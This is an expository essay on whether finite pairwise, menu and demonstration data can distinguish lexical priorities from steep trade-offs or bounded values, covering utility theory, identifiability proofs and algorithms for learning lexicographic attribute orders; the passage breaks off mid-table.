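# Inferring lexical priorities from finite preference and choice data

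## What a lexical priority is and what a learner observes

A lexical priority ranks options by two goods, a greater and a lesser. The option with more of the greater good always ranks higher, and the lesser good matters only when the options tie on the greater. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, and use the second letter only when the first letters match. Economists and mathematicians usually write "lexicographic" instead. Someone with a lexical priority would not accept even a small loss of the greater good in return for any amount of the lesser.

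Lexical priorities appear in several fields. Some moral philosophers hold that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. Psychologists have proposed lexicographic rules as shortcuts people use to choose between products with many attributes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) is motivated by AI safety, where a critical safety requirement might have to come before everything else. An observer trying to tell whether someone has a lexical priority usually has only a limited number of that person's choices to go on. A person who would give up some of the more important good, but only for an enormous amount of the less important one, may make exactly the same choices.

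### The ranking and its two rivals

An official compares public-health programmes by the number of deaths they prevent, *g*, and the number of headaches they relieve, *s*. If she gives lexical priority to preventing deaths, she ranks programme (*g*, *s*) above (*g′*, *s′*) when *g* > *g′*, or when *g* = *g′* and *s* > *s′*. She chooses (1, 0) over (0, 1,000,000), and would choose it over (0, *s*) for any other *s*. She chooses (3, 51) over (3, 50) because both prevent the same number of deaths and the first relieves more headaches.

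That last choice is part of the definition, but it is easy to overlook. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) note in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* that choice experiments often leave it unclear whether a subject has a lexicographic preference or a "dominant" one, in which the subject cares about only one attribute. An official who cared only about deaths would be indifferent between (3, 50) and (3, 51), but would agree with the lexical official whenever the number of deaths differs.

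The most obvious rival to a lexical priority is a steep trade-off. Here the official scores each programme by a weighted sum,

$$V = Wg + s,$$

where *W* is very large but finite. *W* is her exchange rate: the amount of the lesser good that just compensates for losing one unit of the greater. With *W* at one million, (1, 0) ties with (0, 1,000,000) and loses to (0, 1,000,001). As long as nobody offers her a million headaches or more for a death, she behaves like the lexical official.

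Dividing the weighted sum by *W* gives $g + s/W$ and changes no comparison. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) proves that $g + \varepsilon s$ represents the lexicographic order exactly, where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. So a lexical priority is a steep trade-off whose exchange rate exceeds every finite number.

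The other rival is a bounded value, one that rises with the amount of a good but never passes a fixed ceiling. Suppose the official uses

$$V = g + \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

The first headache relieved adds 1/2, the second adds 1/6, and the hundredth adds about one ten-thousandth. The total for headaches stays below 1, however many are relieved. Deaths come in whole numbers, so two programmes that prevent different numbers of deaths differ by at least 1 on that count, and no difference in headaches can outweigh that. This official gives each programme a single ordinary number, yet she ranks every pair of programmes as the lexical official does, including pairs that tie on deaths. Her value for headaches is non-aggregative, meaning that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one.

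When both goods come in whole numbers, a sum of two utilities can reproduce the lexicographic order, a case Fishburn (1970) includes as an exercise in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. He also proves a theorem of Hölder's, which says that a real-valued measure can both preserve the ranking and add up whenever two amounts combine only if enough copies of any positive amount eventually exceed any other amount. The lexicographic order fails this condition because (0, *m*) stays below (1, 0) for every *m*, so it has no such measure. The bounded official therefore has to give up additivity among headaches. Relieving two headaches is worth less to her than twice the relief of one, though she still adds the value of the headaches to the value of the deaths.

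The bounded official's choices match a lexical priority only if two conditions hold. First, the ceiling must be no higher than the value of one unit of the greater good. If the official used $3s/(s+1)$ instead, preventing three headaches would outweigh preventing two deaths, though no number of headaches would outweigh three deaths. Second, the greater good must come in whole units, or at least in steps of some minimum size. If it were measured in years of life gained instead of deaths prevented, the official would give up a tenth of a year to prevent one headache.

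Some lexical priorities cannot be represented by adding up a real-number value for each good, however those values are chosen. Fishburn's exercises include the case where the greater good takes every rational value and the lesser good has just two levels. Let *d* be the value of moving from the lower level to the higher one. Under a lexical priority, every increase in the greater good, however small, must be worth more than *d*. Any finite number of such increases can fit between 0 and 1, so the difference in value between 0 and 1 would have to exceed every multiple of *d*, which is impossible for a real number.

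### Continuity

Standard utility theory excludes lexical priorities by an axiom called continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom, which rules out one good being infinitely more important than another. Shakerinava and colleagues state it for lotteries, that is, for probability distributions over outcomes. Write $p \succsim q$ for "*p* is at least as good as *q*" and $p \approx q$ for "*p* and *q* are equally good". Then

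$$p \succsim q \succsim r \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } \alpha \in [0,1] \text{ with } \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q.$$

Given a best, a middle and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain.

Let the best option be (1, 0), the middle one (0, 1) and the worst (0, 0). If the official's priority extends to chances, she prefers a gamble between the best and worst options to relieving one headache whenever the gamble has any chance, however slight, of preventing a death. At probability zero the gamble is just (0, 0), and she prefers the middle option. No probability makes her indifferent between the two, so continuity fails. Shakerinava and colleagues construct the opposite case, an "infinitely bad" outcome such that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery that excludes it.

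Both rivals satisfy continuity, provided the officials who hold them maximise the expected value of *V*. The official with a steep trade-off at one million is indifferent between relieving one headache for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of preventing one death. The bounded official is indifferent when that chance is one half, even though she agreed with the lexical official on every programme with a certain result. A lower ceiling on the value of headaches would reduce this probability, but never to zero.

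### What Debreu and Hausner showed

Two 1954 papers shaped how economists think about preferences without continuity. Both appeared in the volume *Decision Processes*, and Suppes (1955) summarises them in a review of the same title. Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which a numerical function can represent a preference ordering, and used the lexicographic order on the plane as an example of a complete ordering that no such function represents. Melvin Hausner worked out how expected utility theory changes without the Archimedean postulate.

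Debreu's example shows that no real-valued function, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can represent a lexical order when the greater good can take any real value, as length of life might. Suppose some function *u* did represent the order. For each level *g* of the greater good, the option (*g*, 1) ranks above (*g*, 0), so there is a gap between *u*(*g*, 0) and *u*(*g*, 1). Gaps for different levels cannot overlap, because every option at a higher level ranks above every option at a lower one. Each gap contains a rational number, so every real *g* would have its own rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

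Fishburn gives the general condition: a real-valued utility exists exactly when the ranking is consistent and some countable set of options is dense in it, in the sense that one of them always lies between any two options outside the set. (He concedes that the condition has no simple intuitive reading.)

Debreu's result is little help in interpreting choice data, because a lexical priority rules out a real-valued utility only when the greater good has uncountably many levels. Fishburn also proves that any consistent ranking of a countable set of options has a real-valued utility, and nobody's record of choices contains more than countably many options. An observer can therefore never tell from someone's choices that no utility function exists. If the record is finite, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on the greater good always fits it.

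Hausner's theorem is about preferences over gambles, or lotteries. It drops the continuity axiom of expected utility theory and keeps the others: completeness (any two lotteries are comparable), transitivity, and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their order unchanged). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that a person who satisfies all these axioms, including continuity, ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number. Hausner showed that without continuity the person still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but the utilities are vectors, lists of numbers ranked by the first entry that differs. For the lexical official, the list is (deaths prevented, headaches relieved). A one per cent chance of preventing a death has the expected utility (0.01, 0), which ranks above (0, 1,000,000), the utility of relieving a million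 headaches for certain.

The theorem does not fix how many entries the list has. Shakerinava and colleagues get exactly two by assuming a single infinitely bad outcome and keeping continuity among the safe ones. The entries are also not unique, since one may add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, though not the reverse. For example, the list (deaths prevented, headaches relieved plus seven times deaths prevented) represents the same official, because the extra term matters only when deaths differ, and in those cases the first entry already decides the comparison. A learner who recovers the second entry therefore learns how she ranks options that tie on deaths, but nothing about how many headaches a death is worth.

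### Three kinds of data

Learning about preferences from choices requires assuming that preferences govern choices, at least roughly. Fishburn states this assumption explicitly, with the qualification "to a greater or lesser extent". The learner can observe choices in three forms.

In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two options, which shows their order but not how much better one is than the other. An official who picks (1, 0) over (0, 100) shows that her exchange rate, if she has one, is at least 100, but it could be 101 or infinite. Her answers give no direct information about rates above the largest one she was offered. One could ask her how much better the chosen programme is, but economists have long disagreed about such questions, and Fishburn reports that some deny the answers have any operational meaning.

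A person choosing from a menu may have more than two options. Picking one programme out of ten shows that she ranks it against the other nine, but not how she ranks those nine against each other. Fishburn includes an exercise on a consistency condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under this condition, someone who chooses *x* from a menu and passes over *y* never chooses *y* from any other menu that contains *x*. When the set of options is finite and her choices from all menus meet the condition, a single transitive pairwise ranking accounts for all of them. Lexical priorities, steep trade-offs and bounded values all meet the condition, so longer menus alone are not enough to distinguish them.

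Choices from shop menus can also fail to reveal whether a buyer has a lexical priority. Goswami and colleagues compare two Samsung phones on sale in Canada, one at $479.99 with 64 GB of storage and one at $599.99 with 128 GB. A buyer with a lexical priority for low price takes the cheaper phone, but so does a buyer who thinks the extra storage and better camera aren't worth another $120. Offering a far better phone for one cent more would distinguish these buyers, but shops seldom make such an offer.

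Demonstrated behaviour is a sequence of actions in some environment, such as a doctor's treatment of a patient over several months. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads to each possible next state. The demonstrator never states a comparison, so the learner has to infer one by assuming that her course of action was at least as good, by her own standards, as the alternatives. To do this, the learner must know what the alternatives were. The environment also limits which trade-offs the demonstrator faces. If a doctor never had to choose between a patient's life and comfort, her behaviour gives no evidence of how she would have chosen.

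Preference learning methods start from comparisons or menu choices and try to recover a ranking or a utility function that reproduces the choices and predicts new ones. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and tries to recover the reward function that the demonstrator was pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the machine learns the behaviour. Both preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning usually try to recover a scalar reward, a single number per outcome or step that is meant to represent the whole preference. A learner that considers only weighted sums of deaths and headaches will therefore report a finite exchange rate for every official, including the lexical one, whatever the data.

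### Identifiability

A feature of preferences is identifiable from a kind of data when any two agents who differ in that feature must differ somewhere in the data. For example, if the options in every comparison differ in the number of deaths, whether an official cares about headaches at all is not identifiable. It becomes identifiable once the data include pairs that tie on deaths and differ in headaches.

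Identification can fail merely because the data are finite. The lexical official chooses (1, 0) over (0, *W* + 1), while a rival with a constant exchange rate *W* chooses the reverse. Such a choice exists for every *W*, so a complete record of answers, over all amounts of both goods, would separate the lexical official from every constant-rate rival. A finite record contains a largest offer, and although adding larger offers rules out more rivals, those with still higher rates remain consistent with the record.

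The inference can also fail with unlimited data. The lexical official and the bounded official agree about every pair of programmes whose results are certain, so the learner has to offer gambles to tell them apart. Capping the offers causes a similar problem. If no comparison sets more than a thousand headaches against a death, no number of answers can distinguish a lexical priority from an exchange rate of two thousand headaches to a death.

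## Why a steep enough trade-off fits the same finite data

If a lexical priority fits a finite record of choices, so does some weighted sum. A short proof shows this and gives the size of the weight.

### The proof

We can write each choice as the difference (Δ*g*, Δ*s*) between the option the official took and the one she turned down. If she took a programme that prevents one more death and relieves ten fewer headaches, the difference is (1, −10). Leaving aside choices between identical programmes, the record obeys a lexical priority when every difference has either Δ*g* > 0, or Δ*g* = 0 and Δ*s* > 0.

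Let *m* be the smallest non-zero Δ*g* in the record, and let *M* be the largest Δ*s*, ignoring its sign. Take any exchange rate *W* > *M*/*m*. If a choice has Δ*g* > 0, then

$$W\Delta g + \Delta s \;\ge\; Wm - M \;>\; 0.$$

If it has Δ*g* = 0, the sum is just Δ*s*, which is positive. Either way the chosen option scores higher than the rejected one, so the weighted sum reproduces every choice. (If no pair in the record differs in the greater good, there is no *m*, and any positive *W* works.)

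The proof uses finiteness only to guarantee that *m* and *M* exist. A finite list of positive numbers always has a smallest member, but an endless list such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... may not. The greater good had to come in whole units in the example of the official with a bounded value, but it doesn't here. If the smallest difference in a record is a tenth of a year of life and the largest is 5,000 headaches, any rate above 50,000 headaches per year of life will fit the record.

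*M*/*m* is often higher than necessary, because *M* and *m* can come from different comparisons. The exact bound is the largest value of −Δ*s*/Δ*g* among the choices with Δ*g* > 0, or zero if none of them involved giving up any of the lesser good. For the differences (Δ*g*, Δ*s*) = (10, −1000) and (1, −5), *M*/*m* is 1,000, but every rate above 100 fits. This bound is the top of the tested range, which is the range of exchange rates that the observed choices test.

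The range of exchange rates tested grows fastest when the options differ only slightly in the greater good. Someone who gives up the relief of 5,000 headaches for a hundredth of a year of life has an exchange rate of at least 500,000 headaches per year of life, if she has one at all. Goswami and colleagues argue that lexical rules look unreasonable mainly when the options barely differ on the most important attribute. Data without such comparisons are easy to fit with a modest exchange rate.

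The argument extends to a priority order over *k* goods by induction. With one good, a weight of 1 is enough. Now suppose the result holds for *k* − 1 goods. The comparisons that tie on the first good obey a lexical order on the rest, so some positive weights $w_2, \dots, w_k$ reproduce them. Combine the lower goods into one score,

$$T = w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

and treat *T* as the lesser good. If $m_1$ is the smallest non-zero difference in the first good and $M_T$ the largest difference in *T* anywhere in the record, any $w_1 > M_T/m_1$ reproduces all the choices.

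The weights grow quickly with the number of goods. If three goods come in whole units and no difference exceeds 100, weights of 10,201, 101 and 1 are enough to reproduce the lexical ranking. Decimal notation works the same way. Digits differ by at most 9, so with weights of 100, 10 and 1, comparing two three-digit numbers by size gives the same result as comparing them digit by digit from the left.

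### Three comparisons

Suppose a learner has seen the official make three choices, with differences (1, −10), (1, −100) and (0, 1). At exchange rate *W*, the chosen options win by *W* − 10, *W* − 100 and 1. All three margins are positive if *W* is above 100, so rates of 101, 150 and one billion fit the record as well as a lexical priority does. A logistic reward model trained on these comparisons also ends up with a finite rate. The second choice, in which she accepted 100 headaches to prevent one death, sets the bound. The third gives no information about her rate because its options tie on deaths.

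An official with a rate of 150 would still agree with the lexical official if preventing one death meant leaving anywhere from 101 to 149 headaches unrelieved. At 150 headaches she would be indifferent. They first disagree at (1, −151), where the lexical official prevents the death and the other relieves the 151 headaches. If the learner offers this choice and the official prevents the death, this rules out a rate of 150 but no rate above 151.

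The same reasoning applies to policies, meaning whole courses of action. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough penalty for an action leads to the same choices as a ban.

### Accepted trades and refused trades

An accepted trade is much more informative than a refused one. If the official once deliberately lets a death happen to relieve 5,000 headaches, she has no strict priority for preventing deaths, however many such trades she later refuses. If she has a constant exchange rate, it is at most 5,000 headaches per death. A refusal at 5,000 would only have shown that her rate, if she has one, is at least that high.

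Simon (1979), in *Fit, Finite, and Universal Axiomatization of Theories*, defines two properties that make this asymmetry precise. Roughly, a theory is finitely testable if every set of observations that falsifies it has a finite subset that also falsifies it. It is irrevocably testable if, once a finite set of observations falsifies it, adding more observations cannot make it consistent with the data again. A strict priority for preventing deaths has both properties, because any record that contradicts it contains a single choice that contradicts it on its own.

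The rival claim that the official has *some* constant exchange rate is not finitely testable. If she refused to trade a death for one headache, for two, for three and so on without end, all her refusals together would contradict the claim, but no finite number of them would.

The learner might still think a lexical priority more probable than the remaining rates, but that depends on how probable each rate seemed beforehand. Suppose the learner starts with a 10 per cent probability on a lexical priority and 90 per cent on constant rates, and the official then refuses every offer up to a million headaches. If only 1 per cent of the probability on constant rates was on rates above a million, the probability of a lexical priority rises to about 92 per cent. If half of it was, the same refusals raise the probability of a lexical priority only to about 18 per cent.

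### Choices made with error

People misread questions and press the wrong button, so real choices need a statistical treatment. Suppose the official faces *n* independent offers of the same kind and accepts each with probability *p*. The chance that she accepts none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

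After 100 refusals the exact bound is 2.95 per cent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3 per cent. The approximation is less accurate for small records. After ten refusals it gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

This bound applies only to offers like the ones she faced, and more offers of the same size do not extend it to larger ones. Independence is also a strong assumption. Someone who answers a hundred questions in one sitting by the rule "always save the life" has given closer to one independent observation than a hundred. Asking a hundred people one question each makes independence more plausible, but *p* is then the share of people who would trade, which could still be nearly 3 per cent.

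Error makes accepted trades less decisive as well. An official with a strict priority who errs in 1 per cent of her choices has a 63 per cent chance of appearing to trade at least once in a hundred choices. Five or more apparent trades are much harder to attribute to error, since a 1 per cent error rate produces that many only about three times in a thousand. A learner who doesn't know the error rate has to be more cautious. If the learner can safely assume only that the official picks the option she prefers more than half the time, the learner must repeat an offer until acceptances form a clear majority.

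### Unlimited data

That endless series of refusals rules out every constant exchange rate, but some real-valued utility still fits it, because any consistent ranking of a countable set can be represented by one, as Georg Cantor showed in 1895.

Such a utility is easy to construct. List the options in the record in any order as $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$, and give each option *a* the utility

$$u(a) = \sum_{i:\, a \succ a_i} 2^{-i},$$

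where the sum runs over the options that rank below *a*. If *a* ranks above $a_j$, then everything below $a_j$ is also below *a*, and *a* gets the extra term $2^{-j}$ for $a_j$ itself. So *a* has the higher utility. The numbers carry no information beyond the ranking, and listing the options in a different order would change them.

A countably infinite record can also rule out every sum of separate utilities for the two goods, not just those with constant trade-off rates. This happens if the record covers every rational amount of the greater good and two levels of the lesser, for the reason given in Fishburn's exercise. The utility above still fits because it isn't a sum of this kind.

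### Recovering a preference as the data grow

Even if no finite record settles what someone prefers, a learner's successive estimates might converge on the right answer. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) work out when this happens for choices between pairs. In their model, an experimenter offers a subject a growing list of pairs. At each stage, the experimenter picks a preference that fits all the subject's answers so far from a fixed class of candidates. They prove that these picks converge to a single preference, which is the same whichever fitting candidates the experimenter picks.

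The theorem needs a technical condition on the space of options, which ordinary bundles of goods and lotteries meet. The options in the experiments must also come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and each pair of them must eventually come up. Every candidate must be "locally strict": whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there must be options *x′* and *y′*, arbitrarily close to *x* and *y* respectively, such that *x′* is strictly better than *y′*. This excludes wide regions of indifference. The class of candidates must also be closed, so that a sequence of candidates cannot converge to something outside it. Chambers and colleagues show that without this last condition, Alice could fit every finite experiment perfectly with candidates that converge to total indifference.

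In another theorem, Bob can make mistakes. Alice draws the pairs at random, and Bob picks the option he prefers with a probability above one half. Under similar conditions, if Alice always picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest of his choices, her estimates converge in probability to his actual preference, even if she doesn't know how often he errs.

None of this covers lexical priorities, because Chambers and colleagues define a preference as a complete and continuous relation. Continuity means that if *x* is not at least as good as *y*, the same is true of every pair close enough to *x* and *y*. A lexical priority for years of life over headaches violates this. For every *n*, gaining 1/*n* of a year ranks above relieving one headache, but in the limit the gain is zero and relieving the headache ranks higher. The definition therefore excludes lexical orders, even though they satisfy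 local strictness, since any increase in the greater good, however small, turns "at least as good" into "better". Chambers and colleagues defend the requirement in a footnote, arguing that without continuity "no meaningful inferences can be made with any finite amount of data".

The theorem still has a consequence if Bob's choices are lexical. Suppose both goods come in continuous amounts, and Alice considers every continuous preference that satisfies a weak form of transitivity and ranks an option higher when it has more of both goods. Chambers and colleagues prove that this class meets their conditions. Alice always has a candidate, because some steep trade-off fits each finite experiment. But as the experiments grow, the rates have to rise without limit, and the trade-offs converge to a preference for the greater good alone. Goswami and colleagues note that such a "dominant" preference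 is continuous. It also counts as fitting Bob's answers, because choosing one option doesn't rule out indifference. Any other sequence of fitting candidates must have the same limit. Alice would therefore conclude that Bob doesn't care about headaches at all, although he chose to relieve more of them whenever the years of life were equal.

This kind of convergence also allows large errors in the exchange rate. Over any limited range of options, rates of a million and a billion are both very close to the dominant preference, so Alice's estimate could be close to Bob's preference even if its rate is a thousand times too low.

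Learning a utility function is harder than learning a preference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, point out that even when only one utility function of a given form represents a preference, a sequence of utilities can fit larger and larger datasets and converge to something else. They avoid this problem by studying choices between monetary payoffs, where they can safely assume that people prefer more money in every state of the world. The assumption works for many standard models of choice under uncertainty, but the paper again treats only continuous preferences.

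### Whether continuity has testable content

Measurement theorists ran into a similar problem when they asked which axioms justify assigning numbers to lengths and weights. Fagot, Adams and Robinson (1970), in *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement*, took up the general question, and Adams, in *On the Empirical Status of Measurement Axioms*, later continued the study with theories of subjective probability. Much of the difficulty concerns the Archimedean axiom, which in measurement theory is the condition about adding up copies from Hölder's theorem. (The bounded official violates it, although she satisfies the axiom of the same name for gambles.)

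Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, holds that nobody can verify the Archimedean axiom empirically except in trivial cases. For one death and one kind of headache, the axiom implies that some number of headaches outweighs the death. One accepted trade would confirm this, but only an endless series of refusals could refute it. The axiom implies something similar for every pair of amounts, so when there are infinitely many pairs, a finite set of observations can neither confirm nor refute the axiom.

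Narens also proves that, in all the interesting cases, the axiom doesn't follow from the other axioms of measurement if those are written in first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects but not infinitely long statements. His proof is close to the *M*/*m* argument in reverse. It uses an endless list of statements: "one headache does not outweigh a death", "two headaches do not", and so on. Any finite part of the list is consistent with a system in which some larger number of headaches does outweigh a death. By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order statements can all be true together if every finite part of the set can. So the other axioms all hold in some system where no number of headaches outweighs a death.

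*The axiomatic method in the empirical sciences* states that first-order axioms usually suffice for measurement when the set of objects is finite, and that an Archimedean axiom or an equivalent is needed only when the set is infinite. *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms* concludes that even physics provides no basis for postulating an Archimedean axiom.

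Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, accepts that continuity has no empirical implications by itself, but argues that axioms should be judged in combination, because observations can be compatible with each axiom and still contradict them jointly. One of the theorems he discusses shows how this could happen. Suppose at least three attributes matter, and the ranking of two options never depends on an attribute on which they tie. If the ranking is also continuous, it must have an additive representation. Additivity does not follow from the condition on ties alone, and it has consequences that a finite set of choices can violate. Wakker complains that the exact empirical meaning of continuity is usually unclear. He prefers the axioms in Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky's *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), partly because he regards at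 least their Archimedean axiom as purely technical.

Those authors pair the Archimedean axiom with restricted solvability. This second axiom requires that if changing the amount of one good can turn an option from worse than *x* into better than *x*, some amount in between makes it exactly as good as *x*. Köbberling and Wakker later argued for stating this condition directly, because the further implications of continuity for finite data are unclear. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) opens with that passage and gives an example in which a lexical order has no such point of indifference. In the example, (1/3, 0) ranks above (0, 1) and below (1/2, 1). As the first entry of (0, 1) rises towards 1/2, the option stays worse than (1/3, 0) until the entry reaches 1/3, when it becomes better without ever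 being equally good. If a learner tried several amounts and found no point of indifference, that would show only that none of those amounts was exactly right.

Wakker's objection doesn't help a learner who wants to detect a lexical priority. The weighted sum from the *M*/*m* proof is continuous, additive and increasing in both goods, so it satisfies all the axioms in his theorem at once. No finite lexical record can contradict those axioms, even in combination. An extra assumption would help only if it excluded steep trade-offs.

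Some economic models exclude very steep trade-offs. In an example about consumption over time, Chambers and colleagues assume that each extra unit consumed adds between *a* and *b* to utility, before weighting, and that the weight on each date lies between a small number ε and 1. Under this model, nobody needs more than *b*/(*a*ε) extra units at one date to make up for losing one unit at another. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 200 units, so a single refusal of 201 contradicts the model. A learner who had already ruled out every finite rate above 200 could take that refusal as evidence of a lexical priority, but would need a source other than the person's choices for the limit of 200.

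## Algorithms that learn the order of known attributes

Some researchers in computer science and psychology assume that a person's ranking is lexical and try to work out the order of the attributes. Their algorithms are given the attributes, such as the price and colour of a car, and look for the order that best reproduces the person's choices. (*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) addresses the harder case in which the algorithm must also discover the criteria.) Several of these algorithms work well, but they return an order for any set of choices, including those of someone who weighs the attributes against each other, so getting an order back is not evidence of a lexical priority.

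### Lists and trees

A lexicographic preference list puts the attributes in order of importance and ranks the values of each one. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, give an example for vehicles. Body type comes first, with sedans above trucks. Make comes second, with Toyota above Chevrolet, and colour third, with white above blue above black. A medium-priced blue Toyota sedan beats a low-priced white Chevrolet sedan because they tie on body type and Toyota ranks above Chevrolet. Price is not on the list, so two black Chevrolet trucks at different prices tie.

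In a lexicographic preference tree, the order of later attributes can depend on the values of earlier ones. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who would always rather leave now than wait a month. If she waits, she cares next about avoiding a flight and last about which city she visits. If she leaves now, she ranks combinations of city and transport. She would rather drive to city 2 than fly to city 1, but would rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3.

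A tree that allows such combinations can contain ordinary trade-offs. Fargier and colleagues point out that a tree can represent any strict ranking if a single node may hold all the attributes. A tree that fits someone's choices is therefore evidence of lexical priority only if the learner limits how many attributes can share a node.

### A greedy learner, step by step

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, analyse a simple procedure for yes/no attributes where "yes" is always better:

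1. For each attribute, count the comparisons it would decide wrongly on its own, because the rejected option has the better value.
2. Put the attribute with the fewest errors next in the order.
3. Discard every comparison in which the options differ on that attribute, since later attributes cannot change the result.
4. Repeat with the remaining attributes and comparisons.

Suppose public-health programmes differ only in whether they prevent one death, one hospital stay or one headache. We can write 101 for a programme that prevents the death and the headache but not the hospital stay. An official makes four choices, patterned on an example in Schmitt and Martignon. The last three columns show the result of comparing the programmes on each attribute alone.

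| Chosen | Rejected | Death | Hospital stay | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 001 | tie | right | wrong |
| 100 | 010 | right | wrong | tie |
| 101 | 010 | right | wrong | right |
| 111 | 100 | tie | right | right |

Death produces no errors, hospital stay two and headache one, so the learner puts death first and discards the second and third comparisons. In the remaining two, hospital stay produces no errors and headache one, so the learner puts hospital stay second and headache last. This order reproduces all four choices.

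This works because the algorithm recounts the errors after each step. Take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996 as a model of quick human judgement, also compares options one attribute at a time and stops at the first difference. But it ranks the attributes only once, by the share of comparisons each gets right out of those it decides. Here the shares are 1 for death, 1/2 for hospital stay and 2/3 for headache, so take-the-best ranks headache second and gets the first comparison wrong.

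Schmitt and Martignon prove that if any order reproduces every choice, the greedy learner finds one that does. An attribute that makes no errors can safely go next because it settles some comparisons correctly, and the other attributes can settle the rest while keeping their relative order from the perfect order.

The official in the table may still have no lexical priority. Suppose she gives preventing the death a weight of 5, the hospital stay 4 and the headache 2. She would make all four choices in the table, but she would also choose 011, which scores 6, over 100, which scores 5. She would therefore let the death happen to prevent both the hospital stay and the headache, while the learner's order predicts the opposite choice. This can happen without a large difference in weights, since here she values preventing the death only two and a half times as much as preventing the headache.

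The learner correctly found an order that fits the choices, but it searched only the six possible orders of the three attributes. The perfect fit shows that this order is at least as good as the other five, but the search did not consider the weighted sum. Success at learning the order is therefore no evidence that the preference is lexical, because the learner assumes a lexical preference from the start.

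### What the learnability results assume

Finding the best order is much harder when no order fits perfectly, as often happens when people make mistakes. Schmitt and Martignon prove that minimising the number of errors is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the best order, or even guarantee to stay within any fixed multiple of the minimum number of errors, such as twice. With *n* attributes, the greedy learner can make up to roughly *n* times the minimum number of errors. In one example with six attributes and six comparisons, it gets all six wrong, while the best order gets two wrong.

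These are worst cases, and an exact search is feasible when there are few attributes. Moussa and Liu built an exact algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes but is still much faster than checking every order. They tested it on ten attributes with five values each, using up to a million comparisons and reversing 15 per cent of them to imitate mistakes. The exact algorithm predicted new comparisons most accurately, a genetic algorithm came within one percentage point, and the greedy learner came last. Moussa and Liu generated the comparisons from hidden lexicographic lists, so the test measured how well each method recovered an order known to exist.

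A small set of comparisons often fits many orders. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with five yes/no attributes and three comparisons. If an order may leave out attributes that don't matter, there are 326 possible orders, and 31 of them fit the comparisons. The greedy learner would pick one, breaking ties arbitrarily. Yaman and colleagues instead sample the fitting orders and predict each new comparison by a vote among them.

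They also propose a method that keeps a rank for each attribute. All attributes start at rank 1, and in each comparison the highest-ranked attributes on which the options differ vote on the winner. If the vote doesn't favour the option the person chose, the attributes that voted for the other option drop one rank. With *n* attributes, the number of mistakes is at most of order *n*², because every mistake lowers the rank of at least one attribute and each attribute can drop only a limited number of ranks. If every attribute matters, the method converges to the true order given enough suitable comparisons. These guarantees assume that the learner knows which value of each attribute is better, and that the choices contain no errors except arbitrary choices between tied options.

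The simplest version of the sampling method gives every order the same starting probability and all other decision rules zero probability. The probability that the person has a lexical priority therefore starts at 100 per cent, and no choice can change it. Even if a large majority of the orders favour one option, a person who decides by a weighted sum might choose the other.

Fargier and colleagues study a learner that learns from a list of items past customers bought, without any comparisons between items. They assume that the customers share one true ranking, that this ranking belongs to the class the learner searches, and that higher-ranked items are more likely to appear among the sales. The learner picks the order that gives the purchased items the best average rank. For ordinary lexicographic orders, this takes polynomial time because the learner can score each attribute and sort by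 score. With yes/no attributes, the first attribute is the one whose more popular value accounts for the largest share of sales.

The number of sales sufficient to guarantee a good result grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. The error of a learned order is how much worse it ranks the average purchase than the true order does, as a fraction of the number of possible items. For ten yes/no attributes, the bound for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence is more than 10,000 sales, and going from ten attributes to a hundred raises it by only about a third. The bound grows much faster with the number of values per attribute, roughly as its fourth power. It applies only if the customers follow a lexical order. If they were trading price against quality, the learner would still return an order of the attributes.

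### When even a complete record cannot help

A large enough offer separates a lexical priority from any constant exchange rate, but with yes/no attributes there may be no such offer. Give preventing the death a weight of 4, the hospital stay 2 and the headache 1. The eight possible programmes then score as follows:

| Programme | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
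| Score | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

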